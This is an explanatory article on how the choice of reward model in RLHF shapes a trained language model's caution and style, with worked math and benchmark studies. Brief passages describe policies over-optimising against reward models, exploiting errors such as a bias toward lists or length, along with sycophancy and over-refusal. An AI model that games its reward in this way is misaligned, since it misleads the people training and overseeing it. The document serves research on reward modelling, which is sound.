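# How the choice of reward model changes the values of the language model trained on it

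## What a reward model is and how its preferences reach the trained model

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, that represents how good the answer is. When developers train a chatbot, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make it more likely to write the kind of answer that scores well. A reward model usually learns to score answers from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, so the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

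The trained model tends to do more of whatever the reward model scores highly. For example, it becomes more cautious or more agreeable if answers with that trait get higher scores. Developers commonly choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, meaning how often it gives its top score to the answer that the benchmark's builders marked as best. Two reward models with the same accuracy can still score answers to questions outside the benchmark differently.

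### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. In this last step the language model is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over all possible answers y to a given prompt x.

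Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book that Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Almost everyone then discards the ratings and keeps only which answer the annotator chose. That one choice has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste.

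*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed about which response was better 68% and 72% of the time. It also points to decisions that shape a reward model before training starts, such as what the guidelines tell annotators, whom the developer hires and what the work pays. Many developers now use another language model to label the pairs instead. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

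The reward model itself starts life as a language model. The developer takes an existing one, adds a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, and trains the result on the preference data. The language model at the start is the reward model's base model. (The policy has a base model too, and the two need not be the same.)

The training rule comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

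P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A one-point lead makes it 73%, and a two-point lead 88%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 1.31 if it trails by one. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other answer's.

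The loss depends only on the score differences between paired answers in the data, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it. If no pair compares a refusal with a partial answer to a borderline question, many different reward models can fit the data equally well but rank those two answers in opposite orders. This is called underspecification, and which of these models a developer ends up with depends on other things, including the base model.

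### From scores to behaviour

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, the best known being PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then raises the probability of the answers that scored higher than expected and lowers that of the rest. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

Left to run without restraint, the cycle would wreck the model. Korbak and colleagues show why: if the only goal is a high average score, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer and never writes anything else. This would be so even if the reward model were perfect. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as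 they part. Lambert describes this KL penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. The training goal becomes to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ base)

where "base" is the policy's own starting distribution, usually the instruction-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

This goal has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy/base) over the policy's own answers, so the goal is to maximise the average of r − β·log(policy/base). Divide by −β, and the task is now to minimise the average of log(policy / [base · exp(r/β)]). The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), turns it into a proper probability distribution and shifts the average only by a constant that the policy cannot affect. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and that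 distribution, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are the same. So the best policy is

policy(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability before training by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A large β keeps the policy near its base, and a small β lets the reward dominate. Some papers, such as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), use β for the inverse, so that a larger β means more pressure from the reward. Below, β always means the strength of the penalty.

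A reward model can also steer answers without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Developers use this method when they have the extra computing power for each question. They also use a variant called rejection sampling, in which they fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers.

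### One borderline request

Suppose a user asks a borderline question, such as how to pick a lock. The base policy refuses with probability 0.2, partly complies with probability 0.3 (it explains how locks work but leaves out the technique) and fully complies with probability 0.5. For simplicity, this example treats each type of response as a single answer. Reward model A scores the three answers 2, 1 and 0, in that order, and reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 2.

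With β = 1, training on A multiplies the refusal's probability by e² (about 7.39), the partial answer's by e (about 2.72), and the full answer's by 1. This gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, and dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the new policy. The same calculation works for B. For best-of-4, it is enough to count how often each kind of answer appears among four samples.

| | Refuses | Partly complies | Fully complies |
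|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Trained on A (β = 1) | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Trained on B (β = 1) | 4% | 17% | 78% |
| Best of 4, picked by A | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Best of 4, picked by B | 0.2% | 6% | 94% |

With the same base model, prompt and algorithm, training with reward model A produces a chatbot that refuses about half the time, while training with reward model B produces one that almost never refuses. Neither reward model is necessarily faulty, because they may reflect annotators with different preferences. If A scores the refusal two points above the full answer, then by the Bradley-Terry formula its scores would fit annotators who prefer the refusal 88% of the time. B's scores would fit annotators with the opposite preference.

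The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Doubling all of A's scores, to 4, 2 and 0, keeps every ranking the same, so best-of-4 gives the same result as before, and accuracy figures that depend only on which answer scores higher would not change either. But the trained policy now refuses 80% of the time instead of 53%.

The base policy also limits how much a reward can change behavior. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that the base policy never gives keeps a probability of zero. If the base policy refused 0.1% of the time instead of 20%, with full compliance making up the difference, training on A at β = 1 would raise refusals to only about 0.5%. The same reward model can therefore produce a cautious chatbot or a compliant one, depending on the base policy.

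Researchers often compare methods by how far each moves the policy from its base, measured by KL divergence. For best-of-N, the usual figure is log(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 for four samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL divergence can be quite different from this figure, and gives an example in which the gap grows without limit. The gap is modest in the lock-picking case, where the exact value for A is 0.56.

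Real training runs only approximate the formula. Shapira and colleagues present it as an idealised limit that algorithms such as PPO should approach when run close to convergence on a flexible enough model. Best-of-N, by contrast, follows the arithmetic exactly.

### What the benchmarks measure

A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts with answers that its builders have already ranked. The first widely used one was RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*), in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts where the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

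Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench, *REWARDBENCH 2*, with 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In most of them, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and its score depends partly on the size of the gaps between the answers' scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The best reward model they tested scored 84.1.

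A and B could have identical accuracy on such a test even though they differ on the lock-picking question. This would happen if they agreed on every mathematics problem, factual error and plainly dangerous request, and the test had no item comparing a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to a request like the lock-picking one.

Each of the 450 safety items in REWARDBENCH 2 has one answer that at least partly declines the request and three that comply, and the declining answer is always the correct one. A reward model that always ranked refusals highest would therefore get a perfect score in that domain. Malik and colleagues also left out several categories on which people disagree about what a model should do, such as subjective matters and underspecified requests. This is a sensible way to build a test with defensible right answers, but it means the test provides little information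 about how reward models handle the requests where a developer's values make the most difference.

The original RewardBench did cover the opposite mistake, over-refusal, which here means declining a harmless question that contains an alarming word. Of its 740 safety items, 250 favour a helpful reply to such a question. But these cases also have clear answers, so a reward model can get them all right and still favour either refusing or helping when a request is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

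Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The developer wants a good chatbot, uses the reward as a stand-in for good answers, and uses accuracy as a stand-in for a good reward.

### AI judges and weighted rubrics

Instead of fitting a reward model to preference data, a developer can give an ordinary language model written instructions and have it compare or grade answers. This is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt that tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence it. Someone chose these criteria, and removing "creativity" or the line about length would change the scores and therefore any model trained on them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI puts the criteria in a separate list of principles. An AI judge compares two answers using principles from the list,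 and its verdicts are then used for training.

Even the format of the judge's task affects the reward. Malik and colleagues asked language models to judge answers either by picking the best of four or by grading each from 1 to 10, and found that the models tended to give several answers the same grade. A reward based on these grades cannot distinguish between the tied answers.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. The developer, or a language model working for the developer, writes one for each prompt. Lambert quotes a set of instructions for science questions that specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. A judge model checks the answer against the list, and the weighted total can serve as the reward.

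Choosing a rubric's weights can have the same effect as choosing between A and B above. Suppose a rubric for the lock-picking question has two criteria, "withholds the risky detail" and "gives the user what they asked for", and a partial answer earns half of each. Weights of 2 and 0 reproduce reward model A exactly, and weights of 0 and 2 reproduce B. With weights of 1 and 1, all three answers score the same and training does not change the policy. Anyone with access to the rubric can read its weights, which is an advantage over a reward model, whose parameters can't be read this way. But choosing the weights is still the same kind of decision as choosing a reward model, and so is choosing the judge who applies them.

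### Scoring, selection and training evidence

Claims that a reward model "makes" a chatbot cautious or sycophantic (prone to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) rest on different kinds of experiments. It helps to sort these experiments by how directly they test the trained model.

**Scoring evidence** shows what a reward model prefers, with no policy involved. The researcher gives the reward model fixed answers, such as refusals and compliant replies to the same prompts, and compares the scores. This takes little compute, so studies can cover many reward models. Malik and colleagues point out that different reward models use different ranges, so a score of 3 from one doesn't mean the same as a score of 3 from another. Comparisons between reward models therefore have to use ranks, or score gaps put on a common scale.

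A reward model's scores can be used to predict the effects of training, within limits. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimisation a behaviour becomes more common if the base policy's answers that show it score higher on average than its other answers to the same prompt. Under strong optimisation the average can mislead, because exp(r/β) gives far more weight to the few highest scores. Suppose the base policy refuses a prompt 20% of the time. Every compliant answer scores 1, while nine refusals in ten score 0 and the tenth scores 5, so the average refusal scores only 0.5. With β = 10, training lowers refusals slightly, to about 19%. With β = 1, it raises them to 59%, almost entirely through the rare refusals that score 5, so a prediction based only on average scores would get the direction wrong.

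**Selection evidence** shows which answers a reward model picks from a set of samples, as in best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt from the same small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured how good the chosen answers were. The best-of-4 rows in the table above are also selection evidence. The reward model scores answers that a real policy wrote, but the policy isn't trained, and the reward model never has to score answers outside the base policy's usual range.

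**Training evidence** shows how a policy behaves after it has been trained with a given reward model. Malik and colleagues, for example, ran PPO on the same small model with 17 of their reward models. This is the only direct evidence of the behaviour users would encounter, but it is expensive to collect. It is also the easiest to misread, because the outcome depends on the algorithm, the prompts, the strength of the penalty and when training stops. Unless the experimenter holds these fixed, a difference between two trained models may have little to do with the reward. Results from one grade of evidence also can't be assumed to hold at the next. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on REWARDBENCH 2 predicts poorly which reward model trains the better language model.

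The gap arises partly because the policy changes during training and begins to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Some of these answers may earn high scores for bad reasons. Lambert describes the typical result, over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then falls. In one early Anthropic experiment, researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores stopped carrying over to the second's.

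The drift does not always do damage. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with an AI judge as the reward and checking all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the model was exploiting the judge. But the training was short and used questions with known answers. There is no answer key for how cautious or agreeable an answer should be, so the reward for those qualities can't be checked in the same way.

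## Reward models with similar accuracy that produce different trained models

In the lock-picking example, two imaginary reward models had the same benchmark accuracy but opposite effects on a chatbot. Since 2023, several groups have tested how much real reward models with similar accuracy can differ, and how well accuracy predicts the results of training. Most of these studies measure the quality of answers, using benchmark tasks or another reward model as the judge, and don't measure values such as caution or agreeableness. They show that reward models with similar accuracy could differ in their values, but don't establish that this happens.

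### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied what changes when a developer rebuilds a reward model with a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They pretrained five copies of T5, a small language model from Google, each with a different seed that determined its starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text it learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times on the same data, changing only the seed.

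This gave them 25 reward models. They repeated the exercise at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the assistant task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A developer choosing by accuracy would have had almost no reason to pick one over another.

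The differences appeared in best-of-N sampling. The table shows how often two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same answer from the same set of samples.

| Task and number of samples | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, best of 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| Reddit, best of 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |
| Assistant, best of 16 | 55% | 44% | 6% |
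| Assistant, best of 32 | 47% | 35% | 3% |

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since two of 64 summaries can be about equally good. Comparing scores helps show how much of it matters. On the Reddit task, the summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a typical summary by 2.2 points on that model's scoring. The gain was 2.0 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.7 when scored by those with a different one. Most of the gain therefore held up under other reward models, but about a quarter of it disappeared when the pretraining seed was different.

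Larger reward models didn't agree more. When picking the best of 64 Reddit summaries, reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed 30% of the time at the smallest size and 26% at the largest. With a shared pretraining seed, agreement fell from 59% to 43%.

The pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed, even though pretraining involves no preference data. This is probably because a reward model scores answers using features that its base model has already learned. Fine-tuning can use any combination of features that ranks the preference pairs correctly, and the available combinations differ between copies of T5 pretrained with different seeds.

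Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the policy being trained and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, and it fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same one. The policy was moving towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, and it became closely tuned to the reward model that trained it.

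In an early Anthropic experiment, researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data and used one to check the other. Both came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have missed errors the two had in common and understated how much of the gain in reward was spurious.

### What averaging the scores can fix

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of them out. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores using the mean, the median, or a more cautious rule that lowers the score when the models disagree.

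Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so each of the five reward models can end up with a different constant, which makes the median of their scores meaningless. To make the scores comparable, the team added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best. With the largest reward models and 64 samples, the summary chosen by an average single reward model beat the starting policy's summary on 85.3% of Reddit posts. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. The ensembles also did better under a second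 judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, but its judgments showed more cases in which further PPO training made the answers worse.

In PPO, the benefit of an ensemble depended on the size of the reward models. With mid-sized reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge's average score for the policy's Reddit summaries was 1.43 after training with a single reward model and 2.04 after training with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. With the smallest reward models and the same penalty, even that type of ensemble led to an average score of −0.82, lower than under a stronger penalty.

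Averaging the reward models in an ensemble can't remove an error they all share. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers from the policies trained on three of the five individual reward models, and from the policy trained on the ensemble. Training on the ensemble also doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer specifics has fewer chances to be wrong.

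The list habit is one of the few results in this literature about the style of the answers and not just their quality. The preference data gave no reason to favour lists, yet several reward models rewarded them. Only three of the five policies reached the 50% level, which also suggests that the seed affected how strong the habit became.

### Model multiplicity

In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas gave that name to the general situation in which several models perform a prediction task with equal accuracy but differ in their individual predictions or overall properties. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate models for predicting who will repay a loan, and only one would approve a particular applicant. The bank cannot justify using the model that rejects her on the grounds of accuracy.

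Black, Raghavan and Barocas see both an opportunity and a problem in having many equally accurate models. A developer can choose the fairest or the easiest to interpret without giving up accuracy. But a developer who looks only at accuracy gets whatever other properties the chosen model happens to have.

Two reward models can have the same accuracy on a benchmark and still disagree on many of its pairs. If each ranks 70% of the pairs correctly and they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 60% of the pairs. If each is 95% accurate, they can disagree on at most 10%. Benchmark accuracy doesn't limit how often they disagree on other answers, including those a policy begins to write during training.

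Underspecification produces multiplicity in reward models. In the T5 experiment, the random seed determined which of the many possible reward models training produced. In practice, the base model or the training settings more often determine this, and the properties left open can include social bias as well as style.

### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

The T5 experiment compared reward models whose accuracy barely varied, so it could not test whether large differences in accuracy predict which reward model will train the better policy.

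Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early controlled test. They made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. Each of the ten then took a turn as the "golden" reward model, standing in for what people really want, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 pairings they calculated

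share of gain achieved = (gain from optimising the substitute) / (gain from optimising the golden model)

with both gains measured by the golden model's scores. Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of PPO. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) Policies optimised for reward models of similar accuracy could still end up with quite different shares of the possible gain.

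Reward model accuracy in a domain sometimes predicted the PPO result in that domain poorly. The correlation was 0.53 for safety prompts and only 0.15 for mathematics, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 under best-of-N. This set-up should have made accuracy a good predictor, because the ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in how noisy their labels were.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's errors were pure random noise. They assumed that its score equals the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Their equations then simplify to

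accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

where d is the true reward that comes, on average, with each point of measured reward. At 75% accuracy d is 0.5, so half of any gain is real. At 90% accuracy it's about 0.9. In this idealised case accuracy would settle how much a developer should trust the reward. But some of the reward models in the best-of-N tests fell well away from the predicted curve, which means that their errors weren't simple noise. Errors that follow a pattern, such as a bonus for length, do more damage because a policy can learn to exploit them.

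REWARDBENCH 2, by Malik and colleagues, tested reward models that differed in more than label noise. Across the 113 reward models that chose among 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to average best-of-N performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

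The table shows five of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine test tasks. In the table, "Tulu" and "Skywork" are two collections of preference data. The best-of-16 results come from a partly different set of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the PPO results.

| Reward model's base model | Preference data | REWARDBENCH 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
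|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among samples, but it hardly improved the policy in training. Another reward model scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but raised the policy's average by about six points.

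The main difference was which model each reward model started from. Reward models worked well in PPO if they came from the same family of fine-tuned models as the policy, Tulu, and were trained on preference data with similar prompts. Nine such reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The three that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had some of the highest benchmark scores, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model, so the mismatch came from their later fine-tuning. The gap remained when the team repeated those runs with a weaker KL penalty.

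The published scores for all 17 reward models give a correlation of about 0.72 between the benchmark and the PPO results. The correlation is positive only because of three deliberately bad reward models trained on flipped preferences, and without them it is about −0.72. The benchmark can identify a broken reward model, but among the working ones in this experiment, a higher score went with a worse policy, mostly because the high scorers had the wrong lineage.

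Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but "not sufficient" for RLHF. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it to train their own, starting from a model in the same family as their policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. This is sensible advice for getting a capable policy, but it means the reward model in use will often be a new one that no benchmark leaderboard lists.

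### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can fail to train a policy

As the lock-picking example showed, training depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation in a theorem about reward variance, which is how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a particular policy is likely to give to a prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy.

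If all the likely answers score nearly the same, PPO and similar algorithms have almost no reason to favour one over another. The theorem says that the time needed to increase the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score.

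A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. For example, an accurate reward model might score every fluent answer between 0.90 and 0.91, in exactly the right order, and every garbled answer near −1. A competent policy writes only fluent answers, so it receives almost identical scores and learns slowly. Another reward model might give one good answer a high score and rank all the others in the wrong order. It is wrong about nearly every pair of answers, yet training with it moves the policy quickly to the good answer. Razin and colleagues proved that pairs of reward models like these exist for any starting policy, but only for a simplified kind of policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

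They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabeled a public set of preference data with it. From these data they trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training pairs the policy had written. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They put all the reward models on a common scale to make the variances comparable.

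Five of the six reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, and their variance ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. When the policy was trained with RLOO, a method related to PPO that needs less compute, the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the other five. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training directly on ArmoRM, the source of the true reward.

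After one pass, the rank correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.71 for variance and −0.54 for accuracy on the public preference data. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83. The comparison used only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models compared.

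Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically moved less far from the starting policy to reach a given true reward. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

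Because variance depends on the policy's answers, a reward model can work well for one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the one that gave the largest true gain differed from policy to policy. High variance alone didn't ensure a large true gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the biggest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for this rise to carry over to the true reward.

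### Errors that slow training and errors that help it

Four of the same researchers went further in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training.

The familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer, which the policy then learns to produce. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because training may get stuck on it. An error makes little difference if the policy almost never writes the answer, or if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because the answer then usually won't become more common.

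The surprising category is the helpful error, in which the reward model gives a mediocre answer too low a score. One of the paper's simulations shows why this can help. The policy gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and one of three bad ones the remaining 45%. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the policy's average reward is 0. In this simple model, the push that training gives each answer is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average. The mediocre answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times the best answer's 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Trained on the true rewards, the policy therefore shifts quickly towards the mediocre answer and stalls there.

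If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9, the push on the best answer rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05. The policy then goes straight to the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Whether partial credit in a rubric helps depends on what the model being trained can already do, which the rubric's author can't tell from the rubric alone. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only the easy one. The all-or-nothing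 reward could teach it both, and did so in about half the runs, but in the others the model learned neither.

To test how well accuracy predicts training results, the team trained four small policies three times with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured accuracy separately on the training prompts and on REWARDBENCH 2 prompts, excluding the ties domain, using ArmoRM's scores to determine which answer was better in both cases. The table shows the change in ArmoRM's average score after training with four of the reward models. The policies started from different levels, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

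| Reward model | Accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, REWARDBENCH 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B Reward | 82.8% | 46.7% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 82.6% | 69.0% | +0.27 | +0.39 | +0.24 | +2.20 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 72.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.21 | +2.18 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 38.7% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

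The Skywork and InternLM reward models had nearly the same accuracy on the training prompts. Skywork improved all four policies. InternLM badly damaged two of them, but it improved the OLMo policy the most of all 13 reward models.

A developer could have seen from REWARDBENCH 2 that the InternLM model was a poor choice, but the benchmark was a poor guide to some of the other reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on it, yet training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the second-best result for the larger Llama policy. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the highest official benchmark score of the group and produced the second-worst result for that policy. Across the 13 reward models, accuracy on REWARDBENCH 2 was negatively correlated with the gain from training. Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes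 negative.

The researchers also tried an adjusted accuracy measure that doesn't count a ranking mistake when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since such mistakes rarely do harm. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with them also stayed below 0.4.

Matching lineages didn't explain the results here as it had in the Tulu experiments. The best reward model for the Qwen policy was based on Llama, ahead of four built on Qwen3. However, one study used scores on test tasks while the other used ArmoRM's ratings of the answers, and the two studies trained different policies. How much lineage matters may depend on the training set-up.

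### An average score can hide a difference in values

Using a single reward model as the true reward makes these experiments practical, but the results then depend on which responses that model scores highly. If two trained policies get the same score from ArmoRM, one may still refuse more often or flatter the user more. The test tasks in the Tulu experiments can also miss these differences, because they mostly reward correct answers.

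One comparison in the REWARDBENCH 2 results bears more directly on values. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same combined preference data. The best model from each base had almost the same overall score, 72.8 for Llama and 73.3 for Qwen. In the safety domain, where the right answer is always the one that at least partly declines, the Llama-based model scored 89.6 and the Qwen-based one 79.8. The Qwen-based model made up the difference mainly on questions with several right answers. These scores don't show how either reward model would handle a borderline request. The PPO runs didn't test whether the ten-point gap carries over to a trained policy, because they used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the Tulu policy, which ruled out the ones based on Qwen.

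## Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same preferences

Malik and colleagues found a safety gap between Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models on requests with a clear right answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten public reward models on a question with no right answer, "What is the greatest thing ever?" A follow-up by largely the same group, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found that reward models built on Meta's Llama give relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma do so for words about love and relationships. Neither paper trains a language model on these rewards, so both provide evidence only about how the reward models score text.

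### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or scraps of code. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The 2025 paper uses exhaustive token search, in which the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers might be revealing.

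Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models. Nine were in the top twenty on the original RewardBench, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, 3.1 or 3.2, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. The models' average scores for this prompt ranged from about −30 to 17, so the researchers compared them by rank.

The clearest contrast was between two small reward models from one developer. Their RewardBench scores were less than three points apart, according to the developer's pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table leaves out repeats that differ only in capitals, spacing or punctuation.

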